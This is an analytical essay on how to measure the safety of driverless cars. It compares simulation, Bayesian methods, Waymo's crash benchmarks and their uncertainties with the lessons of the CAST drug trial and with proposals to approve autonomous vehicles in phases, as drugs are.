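The method removes the wait for rare events, but it depends on knowing how rare they are. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulator's designers think, the estimated crash rate will be half the true one. More simulated driving will not correct that error, nor will it reveal a hazard missing from the simulator, such as the flickering lamps on the Columbus school buses. To estimate deaths, the simulator also has to predict how badly each crash would hurt people.

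Liu and colleagues tried the method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated city traffic. They estimated one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate, and found that the software stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. The test was useful to the developers, who fixed the problem, but an ordinary simulation could have measured a crash rate that high. Checking a simulator's estimate for a system that crashes once in 300,000 miles is much harder, because it takes a great many real miles of driving for comparison.

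### Starting with some confidence

The rule of three leaves out everything a company knew about its cars before they drove their first mile. In a post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects to Kalra and Paddock's analysis for this reason, because nobody would develop such a car without first taking many precautions. The contributor and several colleagues instead asked how much driving adds to the confidence people already have. They still found strong claims hard to prove, and how much the driving added depended heavily on the initial confidence.

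Suppose, for simplicity, that a fleet's death rate is either half or twice that of human drivers, and that the fleet drives 100 million miles without a death. The chance of this is 58 percent at the lower rate and 11 percent at the higher one, so the record multiplies the odds that the fleet is safer than human drivers by 5.2. Someone who was 90 percent confident that it was safer should now be 98 percent confident, while someone who began at 10 percent should be only 37 percent confident. To reach 95 percent, the first person needs a total of 45 million miles without a death and the second needs 312 million.

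An optimist who starts out believing the car is safe needs far fewer miles of driving to confirm it. The lower number is justified only if that belief rests on other evidence, such as good track tests and a thorough safety case, rather than on the company's enthusiasm for its product.

A company can also use evidence from other cities. Jang's statistical model estimates the crash rate in each of four cities partly from that city's own record and partly from the others. The city's own record had a weight of between 12 and 46 percent, with the rest given to the wider pattern. Jang began with standard assumptions about how much cities and software versions might differ, but the resulting predictions for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang then assumed smaller differences. An insurer that has to set a price may reasonably revise its assumptions this way, but the FDA would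 want them fixed before the trial.

### The drugs that calmed the heart

Injury counts, near misses and simulated crashes are surrogate endpoints if the regulator's real concern is deaths. Medicine's best-known warning about surrogates comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly, and they had a plausible explanation. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes how an extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to prevent deaths too.

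According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, CAST began in June 1987 at 27 centres, which planned to enrol 4,400 patients. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, to see whether any suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, the drugs had done so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only those patients entered the main trial, a randomised, blinded comparison with placebo. This design favoured the drugs, because everyone in the comparison had already responded well on the surrogate.

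The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebos (3.0 percent). The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The trial continued with moricizine until 1991, when the researchers stopped that too because too many patients had died in their first two weeks on it. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of the study's design, adds that there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

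Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about as common with encainide or flecainide as with placebo. Researchers who had counted only those problems would have missed the harm. Without a placebo group, doctors might also have blamed the deaths on the patients' damaged hearts.

The result applies to the patients in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors wrongly extended it to people with quite different heart conditions. A surrogate can be reliable in one group and misleading in another, so evidence that injuries predict deaths on city streets would not show that they also do so on motorways.

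### Would fewer injuries mean fewer deaths?

Injury crashes are a better surrogate for deaths than extra heartbeats in one respect, because every road death involves a crash, while a person can die of a heart condition without having had an extra beat. There is also good reason to expect an ADS to prevent deaths as well as injuries, because it cannot drive drunk, and Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41 percent of fatal American crashes.

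Deaths are such a small share of injuries that they can rise without noticeably changing the total. Suppose a fleet causes 80 percent fewer injuries than human drivers because it is very good at avoiding low-speed collisions, but it sometimes fails to recognise a stationary lorry at 65 miles per hour. If each remaining injury is five times as likely to be fatal, the fleet will kill as many people as human drivers do.

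Injuries and deaths have moved in opposite directions before. In 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic on American roads, the number of people injured fell by about 17 percent, but deaths rose by 7 percent. Some of the remaining drivers were speeding or not wearing seat belts. Antilock brakes are a closer parallel because they change the car itself. In 2009 NHTSA's Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang found that the brakes reduced cars' involvement in non-fatal crashes by about 6 percent but had almost no net effect on fatal ones. They prevented some kinds of fatal crash, but more cars ran off the road.

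Researchers could test whether injuries are a good surrogate for deaths by comparing how much each fell after many past changes to cars and roads, such as stability control, automatic emergency braking and speed cameras. Showing that states with fewer injuries per mile also have fewer deaths would not be enough. Extra heartbeats also predicted death, but suppressing them with drugs did not reduce deaths. If the past changes consistently had similar effects on injuries and deaths, a regulator could have some confidence in the surrogate, though an ADS changes much more about driving than any of those measures did.

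The fleet's own crashes can provide more direct evidence. Investigators could reconstruct each crash to find how fast the car was going and whom it hit, then estimate the chance that a crash like it would kill someone. A fleet whose injuries came mostly from low-speed collisions would have a stronger claim to be preventing deaths than one with fewer but faster crashes. Pedestrians should have separate estimates, because a collision that barely dents a car can kill someone on foot.

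The company could then publish a predicted death rate and wait for the results. If it predicted 0.22 deaths per 100 million miles, a fifth of the human rate, it should expect about two deaths in its first billion miles. If that prediction were correct, only about one in 500 such fleets would have eight or more. Eight deaths would still be fewer than the 11 human drivers would cause over the same distance, but it would be strong evidence that the injury figures had made the cars look safer than they were.

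## What the crash record of driverless cars shows, and whether it amounts to a trial

Waymo is the only operator that has driven enough miles without a human driver, and published enough data about them, for outsiders to compare its cars with human drivers. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than Waymo estimates human drivers would have, and the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Researchers still disagree about how accurate the estimate is, and there have been too few crashes to tell whether the cars kill fewer people.

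### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark, its estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes that were other people's fault. Waymo's published rates and percentages imply the following totals.

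| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo total | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 0.03 | 0.34 | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
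| Cyclist crash with an injury | 0.03 | 0.24 | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |

Pedestrians and cyclists do at least as well as everyone else in these figures, so Waymo's record does not resemble that of the hypothetical fleet that halved total deaths but killed twice as many pedestrians.

The 95 percent reduction is based on only three serious crashes, so it needs a margin of error. Under a Poisson model, a fleet that averaged 8.77 such crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time, and one that averaged 0.62 would have three or more 2.5 percent of the time. Those averages are 15 percent and 1 percent of the human benchmark of 58, so if the benchmark is exactly right, Waymo's cars have between 85 and 99 percent fewer serious crashes. The benchmark would have to be at least 6.6 times too high (58/8.77) for the difference to disappear.

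Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes may be slightly low, because the company confirms serious injuries from police reports. When it can't get a report in time, it marks the case as unknown and leaves it out. If five such cases turned out to be serious, Waymo would have eight crashes against 58, which is still 86 percent fewer.

Figures for single cities are much weaker. Two of the three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Los Angeles had none, which is still strong evidence because human drivers would have had about ten. Atlanta also had none, but human drivers would have had only about two there, and a fleet no safer than they are would have a 15 percent chance of having none. Waymo (2026) announced that its results in Atlanta had become statistically significant, but it meant the results for airbag deployments and for injuries of any kind, not for serious crashes.

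### How Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done

Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven little. It then divides the number of crashed vehicles, rather than the number of crashes, by the miles driven. This matters because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two human-driven vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower figure would make them look almost twice as bad against human drivers as they are.

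A study for NHTSA estimated that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo assumes that 100 took place for every 68 on record. Without this correction, the human benchmark for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. If police miss some of those crashes too, those benchmarks are too low, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

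The last step is to adjust for location. Waymo's taxis spend much of their time in busy districts, where people crash more often, so the company gives those districts more weight in its benchmark. The adjustment is sensible, but it has a large effect on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts the human rate there at 1.27. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure falls to about 4.6, which is still 3.6 times the IIHS rate. The study covered the whole built-up area around the city and did not weight it by where Waymo drives, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

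If Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes in San Francisco is also 3.6 times too high, the expected total for all five cities would fall from 58 to about 35. The three crashes that occurred would still be 91 percent fewer than expected. The location adjustment therefore affects how large the benefit is much more than whether there is one.

Waymo can't adjust for some remaining differences, because the official mileage figures are annual averages that don't record the time of day. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are higher, the benchmark is too low. Speed probably biases the benchmark in the opposite direction. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes.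 A fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45, where Waymo had none. Crashes at higher speeds cause worse injuries, so the benchmark for serious injuries may be too high for the streets Waymo uses.

The comparison leaves out crashes in which a driverless car plays a part but isn't touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver who tried to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, so this one is excluded. It has a fair reason for the rule, since police records don't list a human driver who causes a crash between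 two other cars and drives off untouched. But if driverless cars stop in strange places more often than people do, the comparison won't show the harm that results.

### What other studies add

Waymo's staff have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues applied it to the first 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. They also divided the crashes into eleven types and found the biggest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections. That pattern has lasted, and through June 2026 Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes of that type where human drivers would have had 404.

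Waymo's cars did less well in rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Most seem to be the fault of the driver behind. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and half of those Waymos were waiting at a stop sign or a red light. If Waymo's cars braked too abruptly, they would be hit from behind more often than human drivers are. Teoh and colleagues found that they were hit from behind 40 percent less often, although with only 13 such crashes the true difference could be close to zero.

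The IIHS study is the most useful check on Waymo's own work, because insurers fund the institute and its researchers did not use Waymo's benchmark. To account for unreported crashes, they removed minor crashes from the driverless side rather than adding estimated ones to the human side. They read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 percent qualified, even counting doubtful cases. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers (60 to 75 percent, allowing for the margin of error). Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

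In San Francisco, however, the rate of reportable crashes was only 35 percent lower. The judgements were also subjective, and the researchers had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

Insurance claims provide another way to compare Waymo with human drivers, and they help show how much of its advantage comes from using newer cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo reports that it had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Those percentages imply that people in newer cars have about a fifth fewer claims than average, so car age explains only a small part of the gap.

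*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort the crash descriptions that all American operators had filed with NHTSA, then compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human drivers' crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half the share that they do for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

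Comparing the mix of crash types cannot show whether driverless cars are safer, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. The companies also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified only seven of these from the companies' descriptions, so Jang used the contact data for the rear-end result.

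Jang's work is more useful on empty cars. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no one inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes that Jang examined, in 44 percent of those with passengers, and in 66 percent of the crashes of human-driven cars. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes. Going by the IIHS figures, Waymo's injury crashes might have been about 40 percent more frequent if every car had carried passengers, which would turn an 82 percent reduction into roughly 75 percent. Waymo answers that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen as much as injuries.

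### The fatal crashes

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counted two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco in January 2025, in which a Waymo was one of the cars hit. The other was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, a Waymo was slowing to turn into a car park, with its indicator on, when a motorcyclist ran into its rear corner, fell into the road and was hit by another car. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

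Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is a worse rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. The arithmetic is right, but if Waymo's cars were exactly average, they would still have two or more such crashes over that distance 47 percent of the time. The comparison is also uneven, because national statistics spread the death in the seven-car San Francisco crash over the miles driven by all seven cars, while Raifman's calculation assigns all of it to the Waymo.

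The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. In the areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's count of three serious crashes to June 2026 apparently includes only two fatal ones, in San Francisco and Tempe. That is encouraging, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes 6 percent of the time. The data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 96 percent lower than the human rate to 20 percent higher.

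In all three fatal crashes, another vehicle started the chain of events. No one is known to have died because a Waymo failed to see them, which matters to an engineer looking for dangerous faults but is much less useful for measuring risk. By the rule of three, zero such deaths in 271 million miles is compatible with a rate of up to 1.1 per 100 million miles, as high as the rate for all American road deaths in 2025.

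Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone, and it has published a benchmark to use when it can. The engineer Philip Koopman has estimated that reaching that point will take about 2 billion miles of driving.

### What the other companies publish

American operators must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most of them. Understanding AI found that Tesla also removes the descriptions of what happened from its reports. Between August 2025 and the middle of March 2026, Tesla reported no injury crashes, Zoox reported five and May Mobility reported two. Some of these crashes happened with a safety driver on board. The counts mean little without mileage. In China, Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the government does not publish crash data.

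Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, shows why one company's crash record can't stand in for another's missing one. Cruise claimed 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared Cruise and Waymo with Uber's drivers in the same city and found that Cruise crashed more often than the Uber drivers and Waymo less often. They warned that the samples were too small for firm conclusions. They also thought that Cruise's human benchmark might have counted some crashes twice, and that its compilers had chosen the higher of two possible rates. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet.

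### How far this is from a trial

An app that offered both driverless and human-driven taxis could run a randomised trial by choosing between them at random each time someone asked for a ride. At Waymo's average rates, 5 million miles in each group would produce about 19 injury crashes with human drivers and three with driverless cars. That is enough to establish a difference, and Waymo's fleet covers the distance in less than two weeks. With cameras in every car, researchers could count crashes the same way in both groups and would not have to guess how many went unreported. They could also compare driverless cars with taxi drivers, for whom Waymo says there are no adequate public data. The trial would still be far too small to compare death rates.

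Waymo has what medical researchers call a historical control, because its benchmark comes from studies published in 2024 and 2025 while most of its driving is more recent. Human drivers may have improved since. The national traffic death rate, for example, fell 18 percent between 2022 and 2025. If serious crashes in Waymo's cities fell by as much and the benchmark reflected none of that decline, human drivers would have had 48 serious crashes instead of 58, and Waymo's reduction would be 94 percent.

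Blinding is impossible on the road because other drivers can see that a car is driverless, and some may keep their distance or provoke it. One driver cut in front of a Waymo and then backed into it twice, apparently on purpose.

Waymo analyses its own crash record, much as drug companies analyse their own trials, but the FDA checks a drug company's analysis before approval, while nobody has to check Waymo's. Anyone can download Waymo's mileage by area, a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers, and the benchmark data, and repeat the calculation. Few drug companies publish as much. But outsiders can't check the mileage, and Henry Liu, who directs a centre for transport technology at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had yet to see an unbiased, transparent analysis.

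Waymo's nearest equivalent to a trial plan is the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a set of recommended practices for comparing automated cars with human drivers. These include reconciling the different rules for reporting crashes and giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The checklist makes several kinds of misleading comparison easier to spot, and it is on its way to becoming an international standard. J. M. Scanlon is the lead author of both the checklist and Waymo's benchmark study, and Waymo's researchers assessed their own compliance with the checklist.

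A checklist describes good practice but leaves researchers free to make choices after seeing the data. In September 2025, Waymo replaced its combined figure for Phoenix and San Francisco with one for all its locations except Atlanta and Mountain View, where its cars had driven too little (Waymo, 2025). The omission looks harmless, since Atlanta had no crashes at the time and Mountain View had two that damaged only property. But under the drug-trial model, Waymo would have written its rule for adding a city before the first car arrived there. It could do this for its next cities by publishing the benchmark, the outcomes it will measure and the date of the analysis before it starts service.

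### The argument that the trial should stop because it has succeeded

In the *New York Times* essay that Schneier discusses, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin likened driverless cars to a treatment so effective that it would be "unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo". In a December 2025 NHPR interview, *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, he said that the most serious types of crash had fallen by more than 90 percent. He thought that if the country pursued the technology properly, it might eliminate car crashes as a leading cause of death.

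Slotkin is right that the result is not due to chance. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the benchmark, the probability of three or fewer serious crashes would be less than one in 100 billion billion, and no drug-trial monitoring board sets a threshold nearly that strict. But boards can trust a small p-value because randomisation has made the groups comparable. Here the remaining doubt is about the benchmark, and driving more miles will not reduce it. The evidence on the benchmark is good, since the benchmark would have to be 6.6 times too high to erase the result, and the IIHS researchers found a similar reduction in injuries using a different method. This evidence supports a claim about injuries on city streets, but Slotkin's hope is about deaths, where the evidence is two fatal crashes compared with about six for the benchmark.

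The comparison breaks down because no one is withholding driverless cars from a control group of human drivers. When a board stops a successful drug trial, the researchers can offer the drug to the patients who were getting a placebo, but Waymo is already selling rides. The closest thing to withholding treatment is a law that keeps the cars out of a city, so Slotkin's argument is best read as an argument against such laws.

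Slotkin made that case in May 2026, in an open letter with the cardiologist Eric Topol and 18 other clinicians. They urged states and cities to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that encourage deployment where the data support it, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue*. They cited efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. Their main evidence was the Waymo employees' study of 56.7 million miles. Slotkin says that neither he nor Topol is paid for this work or has a financial interest in any company that makes the cars.

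The evidence covers one company, Waymo, in five places where it rarely snows, and it excludes freeways. A successful drug trial leads to approval of that drug for that use, and a competitor with a different molecule has to run its own trial. Boston could reasonably ask Waymo for evidence from winter driving, and ask a company without a published record for much more. The letter allows for this better than the essay's comparison does, because it also calls for federal rules requiring every company to report enough data for comparison.

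Zipper also objects that cheap and pleasant robotaxis could increase driving so much that total deaths would not fall. Waymo replies that driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent to cancel the benefit. This understates Waymo's case when robotaxis replace trips with a human driver, because a fleet with 80 percent fewer crashes per mile could drive five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before crashes increased. But when they replace train trips, almost every crash is an additional one.

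### The argument that the trial should stop because people have died

Bishop and Seiberth (2026) are critical of the industry in *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*. One of them wrote, in a passage quoted by Schneier, that a drug trial would have been halted after "so many deaths", and added that a company testing a cancer drug could not excuse the deaths by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

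The passage doesn't give the number of fatal crashes, which is small for driverless cars in the United States. Teoh and colleagues found none in any company's reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. The total is large only if it includes crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which leave a human responsible for the driving.

A cancer drug company can argue that patients would have died anyway, but only if it has a control group to prove it. Driverless cars have no control group, and human crash rates are an imperfect substitute. Still, those rates suggest that human drivers would have been in more fatal crashes over the same miles.

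The argument is much stronger for early tests. Nobody should die in a Phase 1 trial, so a single death is enough to stop it without any statistics. A new test fleet is similar. Human drivers would have only about a 3 percent chance of causing a death in their first 3 million miles, so if a test fleet causes one in that distance, the most likely explanation is that something is wrong with it. Uber suspended its road tests after its car killed the woman in Tempe in 2018, and Cruise withdrew its cars after the dragging in San Francisco. Investigators found serious failings in both cases.

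The argument is also a strong one against companies that keep their mileage secret. Such a company can say that human drivers would have hurt just as many people, but nobody else can check this without the mileage. Slotkin and the Green Book both treat autonomous vehicles as if they were one drug. This allows Slotkin to extend Waymo's results to companies that have published none, and the Green Book to count other companies' failures against Waymo.

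## Proposals to approve self-driving cars in phases, as drugs are

In January 2017 David Danks and Alex John London, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that each self-driving system be approved individually and in stages, as drugs are. Congress has not adopted the idea. But California already requires companies to obtain permits in stages, and in July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, something close to a limited approval.

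### From simulation to general release

Danks and London published their proposal in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, and *Model Driverless Car Regulations After Drug Approval Process, AI Ethics Experts Argue* (Rea, 2017) summarised it for their university. A company would first run "pre-clinical trials" in simulated landscapes and climates to learn how its system makes decisions, so that regulators could predict what it would do somewhere new. If the system performed acceptably, the company could try it in a few real places with trained human "co-pilots" in the cars. It could then operate more widely under monitored permits, and the regulator would ease the restrictions as it met performance goals. Monitoring would continue after approval.

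Danks explained the comparison in an interview for Jalopnik's *Ethics Experts Want Self-Driving Cars Approved Like New Drugs*. A drug can affect two patients differently, and a self-driving car can behave differently on two streets, so both need to be tested in many settings. Drug regulators also have established procedures for side effects that turn out worse than expected. The proposal does not specify how many miles each stage should last or what the performance goals should be.

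### Can a standard cover situations nobody listed?

Danks and London argue for phased approval because they think fixed standards are inadequate for self-driving cars. The people who write a standard choose tests for the behaviour they have thought of, but the car will also meet situations they did not foresee.

They are right that a list of driving tests could easily leave out something like the school bus's flickering lamps. But a regulator could instead set a maximum rate of injury crashes in advance and count every crash, whatever caused it. That would also be a fixed standard, and it would cover situations nobody had listed, although applying it would take a lot of driving.

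Simulation, the first stage of the proposal, has much the same weakness as a list of hazards, because its designers choose which hazards to include. Animal tests are better in this respect. Researchers who give a drug to rats may find liver damage that nobody was looking for, because the drug's effects on the rats don't depend on what the researchers anticipated.

Real roads produce situations that nobody listed, but only as often as those situations occur. If one arises every 100,000 miles on average, a company that tests for 50,000 miles has a 39 percent chance of meeting it. If it arises every million miles, the chance is 5 percent. Waymo's fleet would have met that rarer situation about 270 times by June 2026. The premise therefore supports long, monitored use on the road better than it supports the early stages.

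### Proposals for a federal gatekeeper

The US Department of Transportation had raised the possibility of premarket approval a few months earlier, in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016. In the mildest version, companies would send NHTSA their tests, data and analyses before their cars went on public roads, to show that they had followed the agency's guidance. In the strictest, NHTSA would have to approve a self-driving car before it could go on sale. A hybrid would have kept self-certification for features such as brakes and lights and required approval only for the automated driving. The department left these options out of its next guidance, in September 2017.

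Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, called in 2018 for "a regulatory mechanism analogous to the Food and Drug Administration". Officials would test new technologies before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. He also wanted governments to ask whether the cars would be broadly accessible and what unintended consequences they might have. That goes well beyond the FDA's job, since the agency doesn't reject drugs for being unaffordable to most people.

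The legal scholar Amin Yacoub wants Congress to let NHTSA review all new vehicle technology before carmakers can sell cars with it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles*. He admires the FDA's ability to move faster in an emergency, as it did with COVID-19 vaccines. His proposal covers driver assistance as well as automated driving. It needs to include driver assistance because the evidence offered for it is a count of nearly 400 crashes, six of them fatal, between July 2021 and May 2022 in cars with that technology. A law that covered only automated driving systems would not have applied to those cars.

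Premarket approval would need an act of Congress, because NHTSA can't make a company wait for permission to sell a car that meets its standards. NHTSA also can't license drivers or decide which streets a compliant car may use; those powers belong to the states. The middle stages of Danks and London's proposal, which involve co-pilots and permits, depend on those powers. Congress would have to either give NHTSA control over both the sale and operation of the cars, or leave the early stages to the states and give NHTSA only the final decision.

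### The objection that cars never needed this

The main objection at the time was that approval would be slow and expensive and that existing law was good enough. In *Autonomous Vehicle Developers Should Be Encouraged To Search For Safety* (2016), a response to the federal policy, the centre-right think tank American Action Forum put the cost of bringing a drug to market at $1.5 billion, a significant part of it for approval, and the cost of approving a medical device at between $31 million and $94 million. It also said that a new airliner takes about eight years to reach the market and a new car three or four.

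These comparisons are weaker than they look. Flight testing and certification take only one of the airliner's eight years. Much of a drug's cost comes from trials that the company might not otherwise run, while self-driving companies already spend years testing on roads. Phased approval would mostly add delay and paperwork for them, unless the regulator demanded far more driving. American Action Forum itself describes drug trials and road tests as ways of searching for safety, so the disagreement is mainly about who decides when a company has tested enough.

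The American Action Forum thought that recalls, lawsuits and insurance would keep companies careful. Recalls can be quick when the remedy is new software. In July 2026 NHTSA complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of police and firefighters, and Zoox then recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke. But somebody has to notice a defect before the cars can be recalled, and until then every car has it. A defect in 105 cars matters much less than one in 100,000, which is a reason to approve a small fleet before a large one. Yacoub adds that recalls hurt manufacturers, who lose sales and loyal customers, so an early review might save them money.

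*Regulating Self-Driving Cars Like Pharmaceuticals Is a Really Stupid Idea*, a reply to Stilgoe in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, made a historical argument. Motor vehicles killed 302 people in New York City in 1913, and horses killed 170. But motor vehicles did about two-thirds of the driving in the state, so they were probably a little less dangerous per mile. If Congress had regulated cars after one killed a man in New York in 1899, people might have kept using horses for longer. The article concluded that conventional cars "didn't need federal regulation and neither do self-driving cars".

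Later history doesn't support such a broad conclusion. When Congress passed the law under which NHTSA still regulates cars, in 1966, Americans were dying on the roads at about five times today's rate per mile. Seat belts, airbags and stronger car bodies have since saved a great many lives, though carmakers would have introduced some of them anyway. The death rate fell under self-certification, so this history is a fair argument against premarket approval for conventional cars, but it is little evidence about software that drives.

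Danks had already answered the worry about innovation. He thought trials would leave companies freer to try unusual designs, as long as the cars drove safely, and that releasing cars too early would cause crashes and lawsuits that set the technology back. Cruise's history partly supports the second claim, because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis about a year after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. But Waymo kept expanding, so the incident mostly hurt Cruise.

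### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a driver in the seat, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which includes commercial service. Rules it adopted in April 2026 require a company to complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, Mishra (2026) reported. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a lower requirement of 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles. Members of the public may ride in test cars, but California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* bars the company from charging them.

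California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out what a company must submit before its driverless cars can enter service. The company must report its test mileage and, for the previous year, its crashes, braking events and any times a car became immobilised. The test miles must cover the whole operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the cars are designed to operate. The company must also describe its safety case and certify that it is satisfied the cars are safe. To expand the domain later, it needs an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles.

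California's DMV asks for a description of the evidence behind the safety case because the evidence itself may be "highly technical and voluminous", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It can consult outside experts and ask the company for more. The DMV charges $3,275 to process an application. The FDA charges more than $4 million for a new drug application with clinical data, and the fee helps pay for its reviewers. With so little money from each application, the DMV is unlikely to repeat a company's analyses as FDA statisticians do.

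The rules specify how far a company must drive but not how many crashes are too many. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A system five times as dangerous would still have a 39 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Waymo's whole fleet now covers that distance in less than four hours. A test of this length can reveal a very dangerous system but is too short to show that a system is as safe as a human driver.

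The DMV has also dropped the best-known measure of progress in the early stages. Companies used to report every disengagement, which is each time the automated system was switched off or a test driver took over. The DMV decided that these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. A company that told its drivers to intervene whenever in doubt would have looked worse than a reckless one. Companies now report takeovers only when they follow a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. The new count covers more serious events, but it may leave out takeovers where the system was working as designed and misjudged a situation.

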